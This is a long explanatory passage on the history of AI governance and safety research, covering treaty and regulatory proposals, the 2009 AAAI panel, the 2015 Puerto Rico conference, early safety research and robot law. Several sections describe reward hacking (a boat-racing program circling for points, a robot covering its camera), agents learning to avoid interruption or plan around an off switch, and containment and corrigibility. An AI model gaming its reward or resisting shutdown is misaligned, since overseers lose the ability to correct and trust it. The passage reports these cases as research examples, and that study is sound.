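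Sotala and Yampolskiy considered the most detailed plan to be that of Grant Wilson, a lawyer at a think tank, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. His *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* proposed a binding treaty on bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. The treaty had to be global because researchers could avoid a national ban by moving to another country. The American physicist Richard Seed, for example, threatened to clone a human being in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it.

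Under Wilson's treaty, a body of scientists, lawyers, officials and representatives of civil society would regulate dangerous technologies in every member state, much as the Environmental Protection Agency regulates pollution in the United States. The experts would need only "reasonable grounds for concern" that a technology's risk exceeded an acceptable level, not proof that it was dangerous. Member states would then have to regulate the technology or even suspend it pending further research, and its supporters could have to rebut the concern before continuing. If nobody could estimate the probability of a disaster, the experts could still order inexpensive precautions against the worst case. Wilson's example was an approved failsafe for any superintelligent AI with control over weapons.

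The experts could also issue permits, ban technologies and punish violations that had caused no harm. Laboratories above a certain threshold of danger would have to register, give notice of regulated work and open their records to international inspectors. Scientists would belong to professional bodies like lawyers' bar associations and have a duty to report colleagues who broke the rules. They could publish dangerous findings only after removing the sensitive parts. A simple or two-thirds majority of states could overrule the experts.

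Wilson thought ordinary courts were unsuited to such cases, citing the lawsuits over the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. A few critics who feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth asked courts in several countries to stop it. An American appeals court found the harm too speculative, and Germany's constitutional court found the theory unsubstantiated. Wilson objected that the judges had no scientific expertise and that the laboratory's own scientists had assessed the risk. He wanted science courts that would have to consider minority opinions even when nobody could test them. For some activities, the supporters of a technology would have to show that it posed no unacceptable risk.

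The collider has run for years without causing a disaster, and a court following Wilson's rules might well have stopped it. Any system sensitive enough to catch an unprecedented danger will also stop some harmless projects. Whether the protection justifies stopping them depends on how likely the danger is, which the experts in such a case do not know.

In 2012 Ben Goertzel described an "AI nanny", a machine somewhat more intelligent than people that would watch the world through surveillance systems and prevent anyone from building a more advanced AI. After a set period it would hand over control to a more intelligent successor. The delay was meant to give people time to understand what they were doing. But the nanny would have to be a general AI that reliably did as its builders intended and gave up power on schedule, so they would need to solve much of the safety problem before building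 it.

### One project under three schemes

Suppose three researchers at an American university plan a program that can learn any office job by watching someone do it, and that improves by rewriting parts of its own learning code. After two years they leave to start a company with private money, and two years later they move it abroad.

The board Yampolskiy proposed could stop university researchers before they wrote any code. If they described their project honestly, the board would probably class it as general AI and could supervise it or refuse permission. But they might call it office automation, and the board would have no agreed definition of general AI by which to dispute the label. A board that relied on the university's authority would also have no power over them once they left.

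Posner's board would have the force of federal law, so private companies could not avoid it by working outside universities. It would forbid an AI project only if the law listed AI as a dangerous field and the board found that the project posed an undue risk to human survival. In 2014 many experts doubted that anyone would build general AI this century, so the board would probably have allowed such a project. Any ban would apply only within the United States.

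Wilson's experts could act on weaker evidence. A program that rewrote its own code might give them reasonable grounds for concern. The company could not escape by moving to another member state, but it could move to a country outside the treaty or fail to register its laboratory. The member states might also overrule the experts, or the experts might decide it was too early to act. Wilson wrote that AI was nowhere near a catastrophic level and regarded only bioengineering as an immediate danger.

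A university could have set up Yampolskiy's board by itself, while Posner's proposal needed action by Congress and Wilson's treaty needed the agreement of nearly every government in the world. The broadest proposals were therefore the least likely to be adopted. It was also unsettled which body would oversee the treaty. In a 2013 article published by the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, Wilson and his colleague Seth Baum noted that AI seemed to fall outside the mandate of the United Nations Environment Programme and suggested that a new international body might be best.

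### McGinnis's case for funding instead

The law professor John McGinnis thought that governments should not try to restrict general AI at all. In his paper "Accelerating AI", he argued that they should fund research intended to make it safe. In terms of differential technological development, he would speed up protective work without restricting other work. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he shared the fears that laboratories could hide and that rival countries would gain from one country's restraint.

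Funding safe AI research has some advantages over banning dangerous research. A government can start without a treaty, and a mistaken grant wastes money but doesn't block useful research, as a mistaken ban would wherever it applied. Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, suggested an organisation that would fund safe AI as venture capitalists fund companies, by backing promising teams and dropping those that made no significant progress. Funders would still have to decide which projects actually served safety, and their grants would not stop careless teams from continuing their work. McGinnis's approach therefore works only if the careful team finishes first, or if its methods are good and cheap enough for its rivals to adopt.

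Goertzel and a co-author preferred open-source development to regulation, while Hibbard wanted both. Publishing the code would let outsiders look for dangerous mistakes, but it would also give the code to people no board had approved. Hibbard's two proposals would therefore have conflicted unless the regulators could also control who ran the code.

### Could anyone enforce a ban?

Supporters of restriction worried most about the objection that small teams could continue the research in secret. Its main premise, that dangerous work needs no large facilities, came from Joy himself. If that is true, a small group could cause a catastrophe, and inspectors would struggle to find the group. A single country outside an agreement might be enough to defeat it.

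The economist James Miller thought that most countries might break a treaty because such work was easy to hide, even though all of them would be better off if the treaty were kept. He also suggested that a country losing the race might start a nuclear war to prevent its rival from winning. Companies had a milder version of this problem, since each could justify taking a risk by saying that a competitor would otherwise take it first. Goertzel and his co-author expected governments to act only after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the possibility of general AI obvious to everyone. They warned that general AI might then arrive before diplomats could finish negotiating a treaty.

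Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, proposed using AI to monitor compliance with a treaty on AI. A country could let a machine inspect all its secrets if the machine could report nothing except violations of the treaty. Governments that would never admit a foreign inspector might accept this, but both sides would have to trust the machine. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that voters would accept mass surveillance if AI were the only reason for it. They also pointed out that advanced research tends to require large investments, which even ordinary monitoring might detect.

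Their point has held up better than the picture of a small hidden team. Companies now train the leading models in very large data centres full of specialised chips, the biggest of which use as much electricity as a city. Governments can look for these sites through chip sales, power contracts and satellite images. A few people with ordinary computers cannot train a model that competes with the leading ones. The enforcement objection in its original form has therefore lost most of its force for new frontier models.

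Training a model may take a vast data centre, but copying it is easy, and a small group with a stolen or openly published model can modify it with far less hardware. Better methods also reduce the hardware needed for a given ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treaty covers anyone who uses more than 10,000 chips to train a model, and that the number needed for a dangerous model starts at 10,000 and halves every year. After seven years, a group would need only about 78. The treaty's limit would have to be lowered continually, and eventually it would cover ordinary businesses. The writer Anthony Berglas once thought that governments could prevent general AI by restricting hardware, but he later gave up the idea.

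Inspectors who find a data centre also need to know what its owners use it for. The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers, so inspectors face Joy's problem of telling forbidden work from legitimate work. Detection alone also does not restrain a powerful country that builds openly and refuses to stop. The need for large data centres has made it much harder for small groups to cheat, but it has done little to get rival governments to agree.

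Calls for a halt returned after companies had built much more capable systems. In March 2023 an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. In October 2025 a public statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", addressed the speed of AI development in July 2026.

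## AI researchers who preferred self-governance and safety research

The main professional society for AI researchers, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), considered the warnings about general AI in 2008, and the researchers it consulted mostly did not believe them. They thought scientists should manage the consequences of their own work, mainly through more research on making systems reliable, and they wanted neither a ban nor a treaty. Over the next eight years, many of their colleagues grew more concerned about the long-term danger but still preferred the same approach.

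### The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. AAAI lists 25 members, among them Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell. None came from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute. Under its terms of reference, which mentioned Good and Vinge, the panel was to consider whether people could lose control of intelligent machines and whether research guidelines would be useful. After several months of discussion by email and telephone, members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

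One of the panel's three subgroups dealt with the pace of AI and with popular fears about control. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reports "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup suggested that AI scientists tell the public how unlikely these outcomes were and explain why they felt comfortable. The chairs' report does not give that explanation or put a number on "unlikely", so readers could not use it to check whether the experts were right to be calm.

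The same sceptics still wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, so that fewer of them would behave in ways their makers didn't expect. This was consistent with their scepticism, because narrow AI can also go badly wrong. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" that described its possible forms separately, so that technical work could establish how likely each was.

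The subgroup on shorter-term challenges recommended research on privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning, and on smooth transfers of control between machine and person. It also considered deliberate misuse, such as future malware that might monitor a person or an organisation for a long time before secretly doing damage. The chairs knew of no such case, but the panel thought defensive research should start before one appeared. The third subgroup, on ethics and law, discussed who should pay when an autonomous system makes an expensive mistake that nobody foresaw, and how people might react to machines that display feelings they do not have.

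The chairs called their report of August 2009 an interim one. The association's page on the panel offers no later report.

### The precedent of 1975

Asilomar was already famous for a meeting of molecular biologists. In the early 1970s they had learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and some of them feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to voluntarily postpone certain experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide how to proceed.

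They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that became stricter as the estimated risk rose. For riskier experiments they wanted special laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and they advised against the most dangerous experiments for the time being. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines along these lines and made them a condition of its grants. This gave rules that the scientists had first written themselves some force over the researchers it funded.

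Horvitz and Selman wrote that they chose Asilomar partly for this history, but mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place" for reflection. They hoped their report would be as crisp and readable as the biologists'. Otherwise, they thought the two cases had little in common. The biologists had needed to respond urgently to a sudden new ability, and had met during a moratorium. AI had progressed gradually, and AI scientists openly admitted that the pace disappointed them. Some panel members thought that only non-experts felt any urgency, prompted by such things as Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and its forthcoming film adaptation.

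Another difference would have made it hard to copy the biologists even if the panel had shared the institutes' fears. Berg's group could list the experiments it wanted postponed, but nobody in 2009 could have named an AI experiment whose postponement would make a loss of control less likely. Still, the slow pace of AI was a poor reason to put off preparation, since slow progress leaves more time to prepare, and the panel left no plan for what to do if the pace changed.

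### Puerto Rico and the open letter

The pace had changed by 2015. Researchers were reporting striking results in speech recognition and image classification, and companies were investing more because they had found that even small improvements could be worth large sums. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had also brought the institutes' argument to a much larger audience.

In March 2014 the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna, the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn founded the Future of Life Institute, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*. The institute, which was run by volunteers, held a conference on the future of AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the programme. The organising committee included all three founders of DeepMind,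 Google's director of research Peter Norvig, Horvitz and Selman. In a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", Selman spoke alongside Bostrom, Tallinn and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, and Yudkowsky and Vinge joined the discussion. People from the institutes were now discussing the subject with leading AI researchers, six years after a panel on it had met without them.

The organisers let no reporters in, and nobody could share a speaker's remarks without the speaker's permission. Tegmark (2015) did disclose in *Let's Get Prepared!* that most of the AI researchers present gave human-level AI a better than 50 per cent chance of arriving within "our lifetime". They had accepted invitations to a conference on the subject, so the figure is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believed.

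The institute's review of its year, *2015* (Conn, 2015), calls a document on research priorities the key product of the conference. The institute published the document with an open letter endorsing it. The letter, in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), takes up less than a page. It describes recent progress, mentions the possible end of disease and poverty, and recommends more research on making AI robust and beneficial. Its central demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and it refers to danger only as "potential pitfalls".

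More than 70 people had signed the open letter by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The total later passed 8,000. Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking dominated the headlines, but the signatories also included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known researchers in deep learning (the training of large, many-layered neural networks). The founders of DeepMind signed, as did Selman, Horvitz, Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

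The letter contains nothing about superintelligence or extinction, and its signatories did not ask anyone to slow down or any government to pass a law. This restraint looks deliberate. Selman, who had contributed to the text, told Popular Science (*An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence*, 2015) that he and his colleagues wanted to show the press a machine takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". He thought "a few people" should work out whether an intelligence explosion was possible. Krakovna said the letter was meant to present AI researchers as responsible people trying to build beneficial machines. Tegmark complained that journalists had nonetheless called it apocalyptic within a day.

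The mild wording allowed many people to sign. Selman suspected that fundamental computational barriers would limit machines' ability to improve themselves, while Yudkowsky had spent more than a decade warning about such machines, but both could agree that more research would be useful. A signature was therefore good evidence of support for research, but not of fear. Musk seems to have read more into it. He said that leading AI researchers were "saying that AI safety is important" and that he agreed with them, and he promised the institute $10 million. When he announced the gift, he spoke of scenarios from which civilisation would not recover. *Popular Science* then added a note to its article saying that it might have underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

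### Verification, validity, security and control

The document attached to the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), gives more detail on how systems go wrong and divides the technical work into four areas. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author with Norvig of the field's standard textbook, was the most prominent AI researcher to side with the institutes on the long-term danger.

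Verification means proving that a system meets a formal specification or, in their words, asking "Did I build the system right?" Their example is seL4, a kernel (the core program of an operating system, which controls all the others). Its engineers checked it mathematically against a specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. A proof about an AI system would have the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the behaviour satisfies these requirements". Suppose engineers prove that a self-driving car will never hit a stationary object, assuming that its sensors can see 50 metres ahead. In thick fog that assumption fails, so the proof is still correct but no longer protects anybody. Systems that learn are even harder to verify, because engineers writing the program do not know what it will have learned by the time somebody uses it.

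Validity concerns whether the engineers wrote the right specification. Russell and Norvig's textbook describes a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, its best plan is to repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. The designers should have rewarded it for a clean floor. Verification cannot catch this mistake, because the robot meets its specification and nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check the specification against.

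Security means protecting a system from people who manipulate it on purpose. Heartbleed, a bug disclosed in 2014, let attackers read passwords and other secrets from web servers' memory. Russell and colleagues thought that better-verified software could greatly reduce such flaws, and that machine learning could help detect intruders.

Control covers what people can do after they discover that they built the wrong thing. For instance, a self-driving car may need to hand control to its passenger. A passenger who has been reading for an hour cannot take in a busy junction in two seconds, so the car has to detect a situation it cannot handle well before reaching it.

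Russell and colleagues then apply the same four areas to general AI, where each becomes harder. Ideally, a machine that rewrites itself would prove that its new version is as trustworthy as the old one. But Kurt Gödel showed that a sufficiently powerful consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency, which blocks the obvious way for a machine to certify a successor that reasons as it does. On validity, they point out that programmers could not write down a body of law as a set of goals, and that a literal version would work badly anyway because legislators rely on human judges to apply the law sensibly. They suggest inverse reinforcement learning, a form of value learning in which a machine infers what people want by watching what they do. On security, they discuss containers for systems that nobody yet trusts, and on control, "corrigible" systems, which do not resist correction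 or shutdown.

This arrangement made the institutes' concerns look like extensions of ordinary engineering. A researcher could work on the vacuum cleaner problem without having a view on superintelligence. Russell and colleagues also rejected the label "anti-AI", which some people had applied to their agenda.

They justified spending money on the long-term questions by comparing it to buying home insurance, which is worthwhile even if the house will probably not burn down. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford's mistake is a good warning against certainty, although optimists have made at least as many failed predictions in the history of AI. The insurance comparison has the same weakness as the asteroid comparison, since nobody in 2015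 knew whether early research would help.

### The grants

Musk's money went into what the funders believed was the first formal competition for research grants in this field. On 1 July 2015 the institute announced funding of about $7 million for 37 teams. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports nearly 300 applicants. Musk's contribution to this round was capped at $6 million, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. The institute planned to spend the remaining $4 million of Musk's gift later, on whatever then looked most promising.

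The average grant was a little over $190,000, for up to three years' work. The largest, about $1.5 million according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015), paid for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) reported winning a much smaller grant of $49,310 for a project on forecasting AI, enough for about a year of part-time research.

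Three teams worked on machines that learn what people prefer by watching them. Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values, and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon, a former member of the AAAI panel, studied how machines could explain their decisions. Other grants covered the economic effects of AI and human control of weapons. The Future of Life Institute also published an open letter on weapons that July. Tom Dietterich, by then president of the AAAI, wanted learning systems to notice "unknown unknowns", situations their designers had never thought of, and to behave cautiously in them. For example, a system trained to tell cats from dogs should be able to respond to a horse without labeling it as one or the other.

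Open Philanthropy was pleased with the winners but acknowledged the programme's flaws. It thought the biggest risk was that the research would contribute nothing useful to AI safety. The institute had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some finalists felt that grants of that size hardly justified the long applications. Some applicants from leading institutions with strong proposals dropped out between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected this was one reason the winners included rather little work on deep learning.

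That gap turned out to matter, since companies went on to build nearly all of the leading AI systems with deep learning. But the competition also gave established academics a reason to apply for money to work on AI safety, which few had treated as a subject before. Dario Amodei, a machine learning researcher who reviewed applications for Open Philanthropy, soon helped to fill the gap.

### The cleaning robot and the off switch

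In June 2016 Amodei and five colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley released "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Two of them, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had been at the Puerto Rico conference. The six wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and thought people could discuss these productively without bringing in superintelligence. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

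"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes one problem as negative side effects. A robot may knock over a vase because the direct route is faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it earns 10 points for finishing a job and loses one for every second it takes. If going around the vase adds two seconds, the robot loses two points by doing so and nothing by breaking the vase. The designers can add a penalty for breaking vases, but then they need another for every other object in the building. They could instead penalise any change to the surroundings, but a robot that minimises change might try to stop people from moving the furniture.

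Reward hacking is a more general form of the vacuum cleaner's problem. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can switch off its camera or cover the mess with something it cannot see through. In December 2016 OpenAI described a real case, involving a program it had trained on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets as they reappeared. It never finished the race, and its boat kept catching fire and crashing into others, yet it scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

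Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI on tasks where people cannot check every decision. For example, a cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but not dropped mobile phones. It could ask its owner about each object, but that would save the owner little work. It has to learn from a few answers how to treat thousands of objects it has not asked about.

A robot that learns by trial and error also needs safe exploration. It may try different ways of mopping, but it must not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. The researchers called the last problem robustness to distributional shift. They imagined moving the robot from an office to a factory floor, where habits that were safe in the office may be dangerous. Dietterich's project was about the same problem.

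Amodei and his colleagues described these problems in terms that people who trained neural networks already used, and suggested experiments that a graduate student could start on, but they did not solve them. Their work partly answered the complaint that AI safety had no real science in it. A sceptic could still reply that success with office robots might not carry over to a machine that understands its overseers and has reasons to deceive them.

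Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, who had both also attended the Puerto Rico conference, worked on the off switch in the same year. In their paper on safely interruptible agents, they imagined a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside, which is the more useful task. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it indoors. The robot may learn from these interruptions that going out brings less reward, and so stay inside even on dry days. Orseau and Armstrong looked for learning methods that would prevent this, so that the robot keeps choosing as if nobody would interrupt it again. They showed that some standard methods already had this property and that others needed only a small change.

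Their result applies to what a machine learns from being interrupted. It doesn't settle the harder case that Soares and his colleagues had described, in which a machine understands the switch and plans around it. Still, a company laboratory and one of the institutes had worked on the problem together, which would have been hard to imagine at the time of the AAAI panel.

### A hundred-year study and 23 principles

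Horvitz wanted panels like his own AAAI panel to meet regularly. *Reflections and Framing* (Horvitz, 2014) set out a plan for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford, which he traced to that panel. A standing committee convenes a new group of experts, typically every five years, to assess the state of AI and its effects on society. His list of topics included privacy, criminal uses of AI and the possibility that people might lose control of superintelligent systems.

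The study's experts published their first report in 2016, on how AI might affect city life by 2030. According to the news site GeekWire's summary, they expected considerable disruption to jobs but no robot uprising for at least the next 15 years. Their successors' 2021 report called for attention to everyday uses and abuses of AI. Five years has proved a long gap between reports, since OpenAI released ChatGPT a little over a year after the second one.

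In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute followed its Puerto Rico conference with one at Asilomar. LeCun, by then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, attended, as did Bostrom, Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, according to The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018). The participants discussed a long list of draft principles and kept the 23 that at least 90 per cent supported.

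Two of the principles concern races. One commits teams developing AI at companies and laboratories to cooperate so that they do not cut corners on safety. The other reads, in the Future of Life Institute's text, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." The principle of capability caution is that, because experts do not agree, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Horvitz and Selman's panel had wanted to reassure the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. Eight years later, a gathering that included many of the field's leaders would not rule them out, although the principle is not a prediction that they will happen.

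The principles had no enforcement mechanism. The biologists' rules of 1975 gained some force once the National Institutes of Health could refuse a grant to anyone who broke them, but companies funded much of the leading AI research and did not need a public funder's approval. The principle on corner-cutting did not define a safety standard, so nobody could have determined when a laboratory had fallen below one. In 2018 California's legislature endorsed the principles in a resolution that created no legal duties.

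Even this mild warning about competition was new. Brustein (2023), in *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*, observed that the 2015 documents do not mention the risk that self-interested technology companies would come to dominate the field, a risk that looks obvious in hindsight. The documents also omit industrial-scale misinformation. Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, told Brustein that the mood in Puerto Rico had been positive and collegial, and that "giant companies competing with one another" did not yet exist in AI.

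Aguirre has a point, since no company in January 2015 was rushing to sell a general-purpose AI system. But Google had bought DeepMind a year earlier, Facebook had hired LeCun, and the letter described how commercial rewards were attracting investment. Russell and colleagues discussed the risk that automation would widen income inequality, but not the risk that a few firms would control the technology. Researchers from Google, DeepMind and Microsoft had helped organise the conference, which may have made the subject awkward to raise. In March 2026 the institute published a declaration warning that the race to deploy AI could concentrate power in "unaccountable institutions".

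## Lawyers and legislators who wanted rules for robots and AI

The Asilomar principles of 2017 relied on researchers and companies to behave well. Some lawyers and legislators wanted rules with more force, and they didn't think they had to settle first whether general AI was possible. Surgeons were already operating with robotic arms, and several American states had passed laws on driverless cars. When such a machine hurts somebody, a court has to decide who pays, however limited the machine's intelligence. Unlike Posner and Wilson, who had wanted authorities to stop research that might end in extinction, these lawyers mostly worried about ordinary accidents.

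### Five principles for the people behind the robot

In September 2010 two British public funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, brought together engineers, lawyers, artists and social scientists to discuss robots. The best-known rules for robots at the time came from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. His robots must not injure a human or let one come to harm. They must obey humans and protect themselves, unless this conflicts with a higher-ranking rule.

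The group published five principles online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues reprinted them with the reasoning behind them in *Principles of robotics* (2017). The group thought Asimov's laws were unworkable because no robot can know every way a person might come to harm. They also objected that his laws bind robots. They saw robots as tools, so they thought laws about robots must bind the people who design, sell and use them. Bryson explains in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016) that the group intended the first three principles to correct Asimov's laws.

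Asimov forbids the robot to injure people, whereas the first principle is that designers should not make robots solely or primarily to kill or harm humans, except in the interests of national security, which is a broad exception for armies. Asimov's robot must obey orders, but under the second principle humans are the responsible agents and should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including privacy law. For example, a robot that cares for a frail patient could usefully watch her all day and send the data to a hospital, but its designers have to weigh that against her right to control her own life.

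The third principle treats robots as products that manufacturers should make safe and secure, as they do with toys and household appliances. Asimov had robots protect themselves, but the British group deleted a phrase that would have allowed manufacturers or owners to build in "self-defence", such as electric shocks for thieves.

The last two principles have no equivalent in Asimov. One is that designers should not make robots appear to have feelings in order to exploit vulnerable people, for instance by selling a lonely man a robot pet and then telling him it needs expensive treats. The other is that it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. Boden and colleagues suggested a register like the one for cars, which an injured person could check first.

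Robin Murphy and a co-author had already proposed three laws in 2009, which Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* reprints. The first forbids a human to deploy a robot that falls short of the highest legal and professional standards. The British principles went further by putting every duty on people. They had no legal force, and the group meant them to start a discussion.

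Even if a human is always responsible for what a robot does, it can be unclear which human, for example when a robot learns from its surroundings and does something that its designer could not have foreseen and its owner never asked for. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, argued that replacing human agents with robots might affect who counts as responsible, and that existing law might need to develop. Most later proposals were attempts to deal with this problem.

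British Standard BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots published in 2016, incorporates the principles. Designers who follow it look for ethical hazards, such as a robot deceiving users or making them too dependent, just as they already look for sharp edges and faulty wiring, and then reduce the risk. In December 2016 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international professional body, released the first version of "Ethically Aligned Design" for public comment. It dealt with personal data, law and weapons, and had a chapter on the safety of general AI and superintelligence, so it covered the institutes' concerns as well as the lawyers'. Companies could lawfully ignore both documents, but voluntary standards can still matter in court, because a judge deciding whether an engineer was careless may ask what good engineers normally do.

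### RoboLaw

From 2012 to 2014 a European consortium called RoboLaw studied whether robots needed new laws. Robohub's *Robot jurisprudence* (2014) puts RoboLaw's budget at €1.9 million, of which the European Commission paid €1.4 million. The consortium presented its guidelines at the European Parliament in September 2014.

The RoboLaw project started from the view that existing laws already covered robots. Robohub's *RoboLaw* (2014) argues that these laws apply to any new machine, even a time machine, as soon as it exists. The useful work was therefore to find where they gave bad results. RoboLaw's *Final Report Summary* rejects a single law for all robots and examines four kinds separately: automated cars, surgical robots, artificial limbs and care robots.

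The researchers found that European rules on surgical robots strictly controlled the machine's safety but ignored the surgeon's training. They proposed a European certificate that surgeons would earn by passing an exam. A general law on robots could easily have missed this gap, because the gap concerns the human operator.

For self-driving cars, the researchers had the opposite worry, that the law might be too strict. If manufacturers have to pay for every accident their software causes, they may delay selling cars that would be safer than human drivers. The researchers wanted insurance to cover more of the cost and thought Sweden's system deserved serious consideration. There, people injured in a car can claim from that car's insurer without first establishing who caused the crash. RoboLaw did not propose abolishing manufacturers' liability, because manufacturers would still need a reason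 to build safe cars.

### Calo's commission and Scherer's agency

In *The case for a federal robotics commission* (Brookings, 2014), the American law professor Ryan Calo argued that governments were making mistakes about robots because they did not understand them. When Toyota drivers complained that their cars had accelerated by themselves, the federal road safety agency could not untangle the software from the hardware and had to ask NASA, which found no electronic cause. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined them so broadly that it would have covered ordinary cars with automatic crash avoidance, and the state had to repeal and replace the definition.

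Calo proposed a small body of engineers, lawyers and policy experts that would fund research, advise other agencies and legislators, and submit expert briefs to courts. It would make no rules, at least at first. His own example, Toyota, shows the limits of expert advice. In 2013, two years after NASA's report, an Oklahoma jury found the company liable for a fatal crash after an expert witness described flaws in the car's software.

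Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* doubted that the commission would remain only an adviser, given the record of other agencies. Calo had partly conceded the point by describing the commission as the kernel of an agency that could one day regulate "in earnest". Robohub's *When it comes to regulating robotics, multiple questions are at issue* (2014) complained that he had overlooked existing federal efforts such as the National Robotics Initiative.

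The writer Cory Doctorow raised a more basic objection, that he could not think of a legal principle that would apply to robots and not to computers. Calo replied that robots can injure people physically, which the law treats differently. Someone whose word processor destroys an important document generally cannot sue the software company, but someone whose robot breaks her arm can. This legal difference is real, but it was a poor guide to which systems would cause trouble. Ten years later, legislators were most occupied with chatbots and other software that had no body. In Britain, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee recommended a standing advisory commission on AI in general in *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016).

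Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, designed an agency with more power. His proposed law was meant to ensure that AI was safe, secure, open to human control and aligned with human interests. He was writing after Elon Musk had called for "some regulatory oversight" of AI, and the people he thanked for comments included Luke Muehlhauser and Daniel Dewey, who had both worked at the safety institutes.

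Scherer accepted that AI projects are easy to hide. He added that developers can use components from people they have never met, which may leave outsiders unable to see what is dangerous about the result. He still thought regulation was possible, partly because large companies were doing more and more of the work.

Scherer's agency would not ban anything. A company that wanted a certificate for its system would test it, hand over the complete source code and all the results, and let the agency's specialists run their own tests. The specialists would judge the risk of physical harm, whether the system's goals matched human ones, and whether people could control it. Until it was certified, the company would have to test it in a closed environment, perhaps without a network connection or robot arms. People had proposed this kind of confinement for superintelligence, but Scherer would have applied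 it to commercial products.

A certificate would protect the company in court by requiring anyone harmed by the system to prove negligence, meaning that somebody had failed to take reasonable care. Companies behind an uncertified system would face strict liability, so the victim would not need to prove carelessness. Their liability would also be joint and several, so the victim could collect the whole sum from any one of them.

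### One accident under Scherer's rules

Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian because its navigation program misclassified her as a shadow, causing $1 million of harm. A small software company wrote the program, a manufacturer built the robot and a delivery firm was operating it.

If the robot has a certificate, she has to prove that one of the companies was negligent. She would win if she showed, for example, that the software company knew about the fault from its tests and ignored it. If the companies responsible had gone bankrupt, she could claim the shortfall from a fund run by the agency. The agency would also have to publish a report on what went wrong, as American investigators do after air accidents. But if everyone took reasonable care and nobody could have foreseen the fault, she gets nothing, even from the fund, which pays only people who have won their cases.

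Without a certificate, she only has to show that the robot caused her injuries. She can demand the full $1 million from the delivery firm, which then has to recover what it can from the others. Suppose a court assigns 60 per cent of the responsibility to the software company, 30 per cent to the manufacturer and 10 per cent to the delivery firm. If the software company is bankrupt, the delivery firm may recover only the manufacturer's $300,000 and lose $700,000, despite being only 10 per cent to blame. That risk would give firms a reason to examine an uncertified robot carefully before using it.

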